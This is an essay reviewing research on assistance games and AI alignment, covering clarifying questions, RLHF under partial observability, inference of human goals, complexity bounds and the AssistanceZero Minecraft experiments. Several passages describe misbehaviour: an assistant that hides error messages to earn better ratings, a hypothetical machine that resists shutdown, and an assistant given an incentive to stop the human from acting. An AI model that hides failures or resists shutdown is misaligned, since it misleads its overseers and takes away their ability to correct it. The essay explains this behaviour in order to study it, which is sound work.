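One remedy is to judge a response only after the conversation has continued. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), a model can respond to an ambiguous request with either an answer or a question. Annotators, or simulated users, reply to the question according to the interpretation they have in mind. They then judge each response by whether the final answer fits that interpretation. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question is preferred only if it leads to a better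 final answer. In the pie example, this amounts to giving c a very small positive value.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) trains a model to wait by splitting a problem into pieces and revealing one per turn. The model has to solve the problem if all the pieces arrive, and should abstain if some never do. Because the model generates the whole conversation during training, it can learn from the later consequences of its earlier replies.

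Multi-turn training can therefore aim at much of what the kitchen assistant does. But these set-ups have nearly all the parts of an assistance game with a fixed human policy. The model can't see what the user has in mind, her messages reveal it gradually, and the score depends on how the conversation turns out. Shah distinguished how engineers train a system from what the trained system does, and said that human feedback could produce either a reward learner or an assistant. So the success of multi-turn training would support the proponents' view of the problem. It would be weaker evidence for their research programme, since these methods adapt standard ways of training language models and don't need the programme's algorithms.

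Adding turns to a conversation doesn't change who judges the result. The abstention paper uses problems whose answers a program can check. But when the judge is a person who can't see everything the system did, a longer conversation may only give the system more to hide.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, in which the human's actions are simply statements of preference. Earlier theory had assumed that the people giving feedback see everything. In this paper a person sees only some observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s that produced them. If G(s) is what the events are really worth to her, her judgment reflects

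G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

which is the average value of everything she thinks might have happened. Standard RLHF takes this for G(s) itself. With unlimited feedback and deterministic observations, it trains the system to maximise how good the events look to her.

In the main example, an assistant is installing graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0 (these numbers are invented). If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. She therefore values the silent log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Hiding the error earns a better rating than showing it, although it leaves her worse off. Showing the error would earn the better rating only if she thought the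 chance of a hidden failure was above 5/6, or about 83%.

Lang and colleagues describe two ways RLHF can fail. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the user overestimate its results and gets a better rating for it. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the system does worse work to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if observations are deterministic and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject.

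Lang and colleagues also trained small systems on feedback from a synthetic evaluator. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four test cases. When they built a correct account of what the evaluator could see into the learning process, the system found the best policy in three of the four. The theory predicted the remaining failure. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so her feedback shows only the average value of the two cases, however much she gives. The theory predicted the same problem in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck.

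The work by Lang and colleagues is strong evidence against RLHF that ignores what people can't see, but weaker evidence for assistance games, because it didn't test an assistant that learns while it acts. A better model of the human improved the results, and an ordinary reward learner can use one too. An assistant that wrongly believed the user saw everything would misread her in much the same way. Emmons and colleagues also found that even an optimal assistant sometimes hides information. An assistant might have an advantage where the feedback stays ambiguous, because it could remain unsure and act accordingly. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that act conservatively in such cases.

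### What a passive observer cannot infer

A robot that watches a human work and treats her as acting alone also faces a hard limit on what it can infer, no matter how rational she is. Lazarski (2026) shows this in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which Lazarski wrote with Jaime Fernández Fisac, works through an example with blocks.

A person and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each will add one more block, and the person goes first. She wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block scores +1 and a wrong one −1.

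Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 20% and assumes that she chooses as if she were working alone. Someone who wants A always puts her block at the side. Someone who wants B can start with either block, so she puts it at the side half the time. If she does put it there, the robot's probability for A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If she starts on top, the robot is certain that she wants B. A person who wants A therefore gets B whatever she does. The same thing happens whenever the robot initially gives A less than a one-in-three chance, even if it assumes that she is more rational.

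A robot that expects her to teach can do better. She can see that a block on top would clearly signal B, so she should put it there if she wants B. A block at the side must therefore mean A, and the robot becomes certain of this after one move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible play when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. These conditions are strict, since there can't be more goals than actions to signal them with.

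The limit also applies to a single observation. The odds of A double each time the robot sees the same person, alone and in the same position, put her block at the side. After three such observations the robot would favour A by two to one. A reward learner could therefore come to favour A through repeated demonstrations, though not in time to help with the first building.

### When the human model is wrong

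Lazarski and Fisac mention earlier work that worried about robots which assume that people are teaching them, since people may be doing nothing of the kind. The block example shows what is at stake. With the same 20% prior, the average scores are as follows, out of a possible 2:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

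If people aren't trying to teach the robot, half of those who want B will put their block at the side, and the more sophisticated robot will confidently build A for them. It then does worse than the passive observer. Lazarski and Fisac answer that such a robot still gives people more control, because a person can always do something to get the shape she wants. That is a good reply if she knows or soon discovers how the robot interprets her, but it doesn't help her the first time.

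Some of the assistant's advantage in the pie example is more robust. If Alice's answer misleads the robot with probability e, the assistant earns 10(1 − e) − 0.5, and the reward learner that asks before starting earns 10(1 − e) − 2.5. Both misunderstand her equally often, so the assistant keeps its two-point lead. However, the assistant does better than a robot that guesses apple only if e is below 35%.

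Lang and colleagues come closer to a general calculation of how much harm a wrong model does. They consider feedback that would leave no ambiguity if the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that if the learner's assumptions about those beliefs are slightly wrong, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the mistake, and they derive a limit on the resulting loss of reward. This is similar to calculating how far a beam will bend, which Russell called for in his comparison with structural engineering. But their result covers only one kind of mistake and assumes that the evaluator otherwise chooses as the standard model predicts.

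There is no such limit when the robot's prior leaves out what the person wants. The robot starts making the crust at five because every goal it considers possible requires one. If Alice has given up pastry, it has wasted an hour, whereas a robot that spoke to her first might have found out before starting. The paperclip machine in Scott Alexander's story resists shutdown for the same reason, since staying on is useful for every goal it considers possible.

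## How hard assistance games are to solve, in theory

A robot choosing between two pies can find its best plan with a few calculations. Critics of assistance games have good reasons to argue that the calculations become impossible in anything like real life.

The robot has to plan for everything it might learn. Suppose a cook and a robot each have three possible actions at every step, and the cook follows a fixed rule that depends on the dish she wants. A complete plan specifies the robot's first action, its next action after each thing the cook might do, and so on. Two steps allow 81 such plans, and four steps allow 3^40, or about 12 billion billion. Good algorithms discard most plans early, but planning when part of the state is hidden is still hard in general.

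A person who adapts to the robot makes matters worse, because a planner then has to choose two policies together. Even a single round can involve a huge number of combinations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count them as

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H),

where N is the number of possible goals, M_H the number of actions the human has, and M_A the number the assistant has. Her policy picks an action for each goal, and the assistant's policy picks a response to each of her actions. In the office-supplies game, each player has three options. If θ can take ten values, there are 3^10 × 3^3 = 1,594,323 pairs of policies. If it can take twenty, there are about 94 billion.

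### Using what the human knows

Most of these pairs aren't worth checking. The robot has only 27 policies in this game. For each one, the human knows θ and can pick the best of her three options. With ten values of θ, that makes 27 × 10 × 3 = 810 comparisons, and doubling the number of values only doubles the number of comparisons.

Malik and colleagues found a way to use this shortcut in games with many steps. In the 2016 reduction to a POMDP, the planner must choose at every step both an action for the robot and a rule for what the human would do under each possible goal. In a kitchen with two ingredients, where each player can add either ingredient or do nothing, six possible recipes give 3^6 × 3 = 2,187 combinations per step. The new method considers only the robot's three actions.

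It works because the algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game. By the time it reaches a given step, it already knows how the robot would continue after each thing the human might do. It can therefore work out which action is best for her under each goal and ignore the rest:

α(s) = R(s) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′).

Here α(s) is the value of a robot plan when s is the true state, including her goal. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v(a_H) is the plan the robot will follow if she does a_H. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. They also timed the two methods in the kitchen with two ingredients:

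| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The same change lets the planner allow for human error. It averages over the actions the human might take, giving better actions a higher probability, instead of assuming that she takes the best one. This is more realistic than the original reduction, which gives the robot an optimal policy only if she is perfectly rational.

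In the solutions, the human teaches in ways that real people might not. In one kitchen example, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and stands still if she wants a sandwich, because adding any useful ingredient might confuse the robot. With three ingredients and four recipes, simulated pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught this way. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, but they call this evidence very preliminary.

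Their method removes the explosion caused by the human's policy, but the robot must still solve a POMDP. Adding a third ingredient raised the solving time to five seconds, a much larger increase than adding recipes caused. They used approximate versions of the method for larger kitchens, including one with about ten billion states, and said they were still far from handling the real world.

### A game played many times

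The number of robot policies, M_A^(M_H), also grows quickly. If the human and the robot each have ten actions, the robot has ten billion policies even in a single round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a paper by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, deals with this part of the problem.

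In this version, a human and an assistant play a one-step game T times. At the start of each round, the human sees her goal, which may change between rounds. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but never the goal.

The human's goal can change every round, so the assistant can't learn it once and for all. It can instead learn how to respond to each of her actions, much as a new waiter learns what a regular customer means by "the usual". The human has to learn too, because the best way to signal a goal depends on how the assistant will respond.

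Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

R = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned).

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over the whole sequence of goals. The factor α is the fraction of that total the players must match, here 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would have earned 900 over a thousand rounds, the target is about 569, and players who earned 500 have a regret of about 69.

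The theorem gives each player an algorithm such that regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Computing time grows only polynomially with N, M_H, M_A and T. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to about T^(1/2), and no algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on average regret takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds at the slower rate and four times as many at the faster one.

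These guarantees are informative only for very long games. If each player has three actions and every hidden constant in the bounds is 1, the first bound becomes informative after about 15 billion rounds and the second after about 18 million. The algorithms might learn much faster in practice, since these are worst-case bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

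### Where the 63% comes from

Suppose a person has k buttons, each of which only sends a signal to a kitchen robot. The robot can cook many menus, and each menu would satisfy some of the cravings she might have. The pair must choose which k menus the buttons stand for, so that as many cravings as possible lead to a satisfying meal.

This is the maximum coverage problem, which computer scientists have studied for decades. An obvious method is to keep choosing whichever menu satisfies the most remaining cravings, but this doesn't always cover as many as possible. For example, there might be six cravings and two buttons, where menu A satisfies cravings 1, 2 and 3, menu B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and menu C satisfies 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method starts with C and covers only five cravings, although A and B together would cover all six.

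But it always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best, so after k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible coverage, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that doing better than 63% on every instance of this problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use his result to show that, for any α above 1 − 1/e, every efficient learning algorithm for assistance games fails on some games unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and with a reasonable chance of answering yes when that is correct. Few computer scientists expect RP and NP to be equal.

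The proof turns a learning algorithm into a way of solving coverage problems. We write a coverage problem as an assistance game, draw cravings at random and run the algorithm. If the algorithm could beat 63%, we could soon tell from one of the pairs of policies it tried whether k menus could cover everything. Feige showed that this is hard to determine.

The problem is hard because the person has too few signals. With a button for every menu, it would be trivial. Human irrationality and a bad prior aren't the cause, since the problem stays hard even if one planner chooses both policies and knows how likely each goal is. People who can talk have plenty of signals, although actions that also affect the reward, as they do in the office, would still complicate matters. The result also concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that ordinary games are hard.

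### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach 63% in every game by treating an assistant policy as a set of pairs, each a human action and the assistant's response to it. For a given goal, the set is worth as much as its best pair, since the human can choose that pair's action. Adding pairs to the set has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. In the office game with θ = 0.49, the pair "she makes one of each, the robot makes fifty of each" is worth 51 on its own. If the set already contains "she makes two staples, the robot makes ninety", which is worth about 46.9, adding the first pair gains only about 4.1.

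Submodular problems have good approximate solutions. One algorithm first allows fractional choices, such as two-thirds of one response and one-third of another. This makes the problem concave, so it has no false peaks and known methods can handle it. Rounding the fractions to a real policy then keeps at least 63% of the value on average.

That would be enough if one planner controlled both players. To let the two act separately, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner's algorithm herself. Before each round, she uses her past goals to compute a policy for both players, then follows her own half of it. The assistant doesn't know the policy she computed. It keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns from the rewards which response to that action works best.

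If she changed her signals all the time, the assistant would never catch up. The planner's algorithm is therefore designed to be stable, changing policy only about √T times. The assistant is designed to adapt, and it loses about √(Tp) while catching up if her policy changes p times. With p = √T, this loss is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), the rate in the theorem.

To reach the faster rate, she tells the assistant each time she changes policy. Before the game, the players agree on a random string of actions that serves as an alarm, and on a code for assistant policies. When she changes policy, she plays the alarm and then spells out the assistant's new policy in the code. If each player has three actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the alarm takes 26 rounds and the policy takes three. During those 29 rounds, she chooses her orders of paperclips and staples to send the message, regardless of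 what she wants.

### What the theorem requires

The repeated game differs from the 2016 game in several ways:

| | Original game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | one goal throughout | may change every round |
| What the assistant sees | states and actions | her action and the reward |
| Prior over goals | both players know it | not needed |
| Effect of earlier moves | can change the later situation | none, apart from what the players learn |

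Like the 2016 reduction, the new theorem assumes that someone can program both players. Malik and colleagues had moved away from that assumption by planning around an imperfect human. The new theorem's version is demanding because it requires the human to run an algorithm for submodular maximisation, which no one will do before an everyday task.

The assistant's half may still be useful with real people. If a person has fixed habits, the assistant will learn to respond to them almost as well as possible. But the 63% guarantee no longer holds, since her habits might reveal very little about what she wants.

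Letting the assistant see the reward changes the problem more. In the original game, the robot has to infer θ because it can't see the reward. The assistant in the repeated game has no list of goals that could be wrong. If someone wants rubber bands and the assistant can make them, it can try making some and observe that the reward goes up. But someone has to supply an accurate reward after every round. If the reward is a person's rating, the assistant can get a higher reward by hiding its failures, as in Lang and colleagues' work on RLHF.

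The goals can change, but they must not react to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this condition matters, using a game in which the assistant has to name the human's goal and she has one fewer signal than there are goals. An adversary who watches the game can always pick a goal that the pair will communicate at most half the time. With N goals, some fixed code would have worked in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. Over T rounds, the players therefore score at least T(N − 2)/(2N) less than the best fixed pair of strategies, however long they learn. For ten goals, that is 40% of all rounds. With five or more goals, the loss still grows in proportion to T even when the target is only 63% of the best pair's score.

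People's preferences don't usually change in the way that is worst for their assistant. But Russell worries about recommendation systems that change what users want, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those systems.

Finally, the sets of goals and actions have to be finite, and in practice fairly small. A wall five blocks wide and five high, where each cell is either filled or empty, has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible designs. Because the number of goals grows exponentially with the size of the wall, computing time that is polynomial in the number of goals is still exponential in the size of the wall. The experiments with AssistanceZero, which involve whole houses, rely on approximation and have no such guarantees.

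### Helping without inferring the goal

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), at the University of Washington, prove a different kind of result in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*. They study a helper that shares a person's objective but sees only her actions and no reward. The helper doesn't try to work out the objective.

One application is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk. She adjusts her steps to save effort, and the device can see her movements but can't feel how tired she is. Isa (2026), on a poster for *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, describes how the helper uses her adjustments. It commits to a simple rule for how its action u will respond to her action x:

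u = u_old + νL(x − x_old).

L sets the direction of the response and ν sets its strength. The person then adjusts x until she is comfortable. She should end up no worse off, because she could have stayed at the old point. The helper then starts again from the new point with a different L.

For example, suppose her cost is ½x² + ½u², which is lowest when both are zero, and they start at x = 1, u = 1, where the cost is 1. The helper first holds u still, and she moves x to 0, which lowers the cost to ½. The helper then makes u rise and fall with x, so that u = 1 + x, and she settles at x = −½, where u = ½ and the cost is ¼. Each time the helper switches between these two rules, the cost halves. Her adjustments lead both of them to the minimum, even though the helper never learns the formula for the cost.

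Isa and colleagues prove that the cost approaches its minimum at a steady rate like this if it is smooth and satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which implies that there are no false minima where she could get stuck. The rules the helper tries must also line up well enough with directions of improvement. If her adjustments are noisy, the cost settles near the minimum instead of reaching it, and a stronger response amplifies the noise.

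An earlier version, *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), had no such proof but included experiments with people. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible, while the algorithm controlled a second input. The circle's radius was the cost. In the simplest experiment, with 80 participants, the algorithm's estimate approached the minimum from all eight starting points within ten iterations, and it did the same in three harder experiments with 20 participants each. The main limitation, as Isa, Ratliff and Burden acknowledge, is that the experimenters chose the cost. The participants had one clear objective and could see at every moment how well they were doing.

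This work supports assistance games as a problem statement. Assistance games are defined mainly by a shared objective that only the person knows, and a group outside Berkeley found that problem worth solving. But the group's members come from robotics and control, so their work is weak evidence that the alignment research influenced them.

It also avoids most of the paradigm's tools. The helper has no prior, no beliefs about θ and no model of the human beyond the assumption that she improves her own situation. Isa and colleagues count this as an advantage, because inferring a cost from behaviour can be hard and sensitive to the data. But the helper can't do anything until she responds. It could not finish a roof while she works elsewhere, and it would be no use for choices whose effects she feels only years later.

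The lack of beliefs also matters for safety. The machine in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain about her goal, and a helper with no beliefs about her goal can't defer for that reason. It also can't conclude, as Carey's robot does, that her order to stop must be a mistake. Whether she can switch it off depends on how engineers build the switch. The same is true of the assistant in the repeated game, because it learns which responses earn rewards without forming beliefs about her goal. Both algorithms avoid the computationally demanding inference that critics complained about, but they also lack the uncertainty that Russell's argument for deference relies on.

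### What "provable" means in these results

The theorem about the repeated game partly resembles the one Russell sketched in *Human Compatible*. The 63% guarantee also accounts for computing power, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP.

But the guarantee covers total reward. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the worst possible response loses no more than one round's reward. If the best pair would earn 1 every time, the players can meet the guarantee while earning nothing in 37% of rounds. The assistant also has to try bad responses to find out that they are bad. This is tolerable when a bad response produces ninety unwanted staples, but not when it kills people, because they can't learn from it afterwards.

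The proofs also assume that the set-up is correct. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, as in Carey's example, so that the assistant in the repeated game receives a high reward whenever the human receives a low one. Its learning algorithm still works as well as before, so it learns to give her the response she likes least. The helper in the Washington group's work can't have this error, because it receives no reward, but it depends on the human moving towards what is good for her, and if she misjudges that, it helps her get to the wrong place.

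Malik and colleagues' planner can at least account for human mistakes, provided it has an accurate model of how a person makes them. None of these results puts an upper limit on how much people lose when that model is wrong, and Russell's comparison with structural engineering calls for calculating such a limit.

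## The Minecraft experiments, in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether an approximate method, without the kind of guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved, could help someone build a whole house. Their AssistanceZero paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, is the main experimental evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems.

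### The building task

The test environment, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. On each step, the person and the assistant can each move one cell, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every location and block type separately gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although a player can only reach nearby blocks. The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does with them. Neither can send the other a message.

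The goals are houses from CraftAssist, a dataset that other researchers collected by asking people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and set some houses aside for testing. So the goals are things people chose to build, unlike the lemons and gemstones of earlier experiments.

The grid allows more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work on assistance games had fewer than twenty. The assistant has less to find out than the number of goals implies, because almost all arrangements of blocks look like rubble, whereas houses have floors, walls and roofs. An assistant that has trained on many houses can therefore infer a lot from a few blocks. It needs to know very little about the particular house for some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, and a great deal for others, such as adding the final decorations.

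The reward is the fall in edit distance,

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where d is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current building into the goal. If a house is twelve actions from completion and either player places a correct block, the distance falls to eleven and both players get +1.

The formula doesn't include the person's effort. The assistant still has a reason to help, because the discount factor of 0.95 per step makes blocks worth more the sooner they are placed. A correct block placed twenty steps from now counts for 0.95^20, or about 0.36, as much as one placed now. Help also matters because the person may not finish alone within the 1,500 steps of a game.

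### Why a standard method learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. PPO plays many games and makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. It had already worked on a very small assistance problem. In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* recalls that PPO found good policies for helping simple simulated people. A conventional POMDP solver ran for hours and confirmed that some of these policies were optimal.

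In the building game, PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. The first version of the PPO assistant that couldn't see the blueprint contributed nothing. The simulated human took 203 actions with this assistant and 200 without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. At the start of training, the assistant places and breaks blocks more or less at random. If one in ten of these actions is right (an invented number), the average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while doing nothing gives a reward of zero. PPO soon learns to leave the blocks alone, and an assistant that never builds can't discover when building would increase the reward. The shared reward adds to the problem. The score after each of the assistant's actions also includes everything the human does, so one good block from the assistant is hard to detect among dozens from the human.

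The experiments covered 21 combinations of changes to PPO. The best assistant built 7.2% of the house and saved the simulated human nine actions. The worst did more harm than good, contributing −14%.

For the best version, Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Suppose a house needs ten more blocks and the person would place five of them. Under the shared reward, the assistant earns ten whoever places the blocks. If it is rewarded only for the blocks it places, it earns five by working beside her and ten by stopping her and placing them all itself. In a footnote, Laidlaw and colleagues say that this altered problem is no longer an assistance game and "could be dangerous", since the assistant may have an incentive to prevent the human from acting. They don't report that any assistant did so. But the warning applies well beyond Minecraft,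 because engineers who train any kind of helper will be tempted to reduce noise in the same way.

### How AssistanceZero chooses an action

PPO had to learn what the house looked like and how to help build it at the same time, from one noisy score. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves in chess and Go by simulating how the game might continue. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, which determine the position each move leads to and who wins. An assistant can't simulate ahead in the same way, because what happens next depends partly on the human, and the value of the result depends on the house the human wants, which the assistant isn't told.

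AssistanceZero fills these gaps with a neural network that takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, known as heads:

- The policy head suggests which actions are worth trying.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each thing the person might do next.

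The four heads feed a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game as branches of a tree. To simulate one step, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws one for the human from the fourth head's probabilities, and updates the grid. It then adds the reward, averaged over the houses that are possible according to the goal head. During training, the search runs a hundred simulations for each decision, concentrating on actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The assistant is more likely to take actions that the search has tried more often.

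A decision about one block shows how the predictions fit together (the probabilities are invented). The assistant is next to a stone wall, and the goal head gives a 40% chance that the wall should be one row higher. If the assistant puts a stone in the next row now, the expected reward is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

It could instead wait for one step and watch the person. If the wall should be higher, she has a 50% chance of starting the new row on her next move. If it shouldn't, she has a 5% chance of putting a block there by mistake. The total probability that she places one is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. If she does, the chance that the wall should be higher rises to 0.2/0.23, or 87%, and adding a stone beside hers is worth 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74. If she doesn't, the chance falls to 26% and the assistant should leave the wall alone. Waiting is therefore worth

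0.95 × 0.23 × 0.74 ≈ 0.16,

which is better than −0.2. The assistant doesn't have to stand idle in the meantime. If it is 95% sure that a block in the foundation has to go, breaking that block is worth 0.9 immediately, and it can watch her while it works.

No computer could store a separate probability for each of 10^400 houses. The goal head needs only ten numbers for each of the 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in total. Separate probabilities for each cell can't express relationships between cells, such as that two cells will be either both wood or both glass. This doesn't affect the expected reward of a single action, because the edit distance is a sum over cells. When the person places a block of wood, the network can revise its predictions for those two cells at once.

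Critics such as Shah doubted that anyone could handle explicit probabilities over an enormous range of goals in time for advanced AI. AssistanceZero shows that this is possible when the goal divides into parts, as a Minecraft building divides into cells. It is less clear how to divide up human values in general, since one missing item, such as breathable air, can make all the others worthless.

The goal head learns from the true house, and the human-action head learns from the simulated human's actual moves. The policy head learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns to match the rewards that followed. The goal head tended to fit the latest houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25% of the house with the penalty and 18% without it. An assistant with no memory of earlier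 steps built nothing useful.

### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants in a thousand games that used houses from the test set. The simulated human in this comparison was a network trained to imitate real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First PPO version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
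| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair completed more of the house even though the human placed and broke about a fifth fewer blocks. Search is essential to this method of training, but the trained assistant apparently doesn't need it. In the last row, the assistant followed its policy head directly, with no search, and did just as well. So AssistanceZero didn't beat PPO merely by using more computation during the test.

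The training runs were less evenly matched. According to the settings in the appendix, AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps and the PPO assistant on about 5 million, and AssistanceZero also used far more computation per step. PPO might have improved with more training, but an assistant that has stopped building learns little from extra steps, so the difference in training probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

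### Building a model of the human

A good score with a simulated human is of little use if real people behave differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior, which fall into three groups.

They trained two models by reinforcement learning to build houses as efficiently as possible. These correspond to the common assumption that people are rational apart from some random error. Another three imitated real players, using data from 18 games by five people, who built alone in half the games and with an experienced Minecraft player in the rest. The last three used piKL, a method that runs a tree search for actions that earn reward but starts from an imitation model, so the chosen actions also resemble what a person would do.

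The table compares the best model in each of the last two groups with the two efficient builders. Prediction error (cross-entropy) measures how poorly a model predicts the actions of real people building alone. The other columns show how much of the house each model had built after a given time.

| Human model | Prediction error | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
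| Trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

At first, the efficient models build more than twice as fast as people, and they predict people's actions badly. The imitation model predicts well, but its small errors accumulate. One misplaced block leads to a situation that isn't in the training data, where the model is more likely to make another mistake. The piKL model predicts almost as well and builds at close to human speed, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the balance between imitation and planning until it did.

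They also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall. Those trained with the efficient builders, which reflect the common theoretical assumption that people are nearly rational, did worst. Most combinations still reduced the human's work, so a misspecified human model usually made the assistant less useful without making it harmful. However, the worst an assistant can do in this game is put blocks in the wrong place.

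The piKL model plans as though the other player will do nothing, so it never deliberately teaches the assistant. It may learn some cooperative behavior from the half of its data in which people had help. AssistanceZero therefore finds an approximate best response to a fixed human policy, as in the work of Fern and colleagues. AssistanceZero leaves out the mutual adaptation that CIRL added in 2016.

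### Against assistants trained by imitation

Once they had the piKL model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others they designed to resemble early stages of language model training.

To make the first assistant, they had the imitation model build 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. They compare this to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The assistant works like an autocomplete tool, acting when it predicts the human's next action with high confidence. To make the second, they trained this network further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded games. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns from examples of good answers.

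| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 66 actions, while the other two saved four or five. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine games of expert help to imitate. AssistanceZero practised for the equivalent of several thousand games with a simulated partner and got a reward based on the true house. The experiment shows that when expert demonstrations are scarce, practising with a good simulated human works much better than imitating them. It doesn't show how an assistant would do after imitating thousands of expert games, which is closer to how developers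 train language models.

The comparison also omits RLHF, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. They explain that RLHF usually assumes a single agent and would require someone to judge individual actions in isolation. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody can say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They add that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the results of RLHF. These are reasonable grounds for the omission, but without RLHF in the comparison, the experiment can't support the claim that assistance games work better than RLHF.

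A reward learner of the kind that Shah and his co-authors described would have been a more direct comparison. It would watch the person for a while, settle on the most likely house, and build it without updating its guess. Comparing AssistanceZero with that system would show how much an assistant gains by continuing to learn while it works, which the house experiments don't measure.

### Sixteen people and their houses

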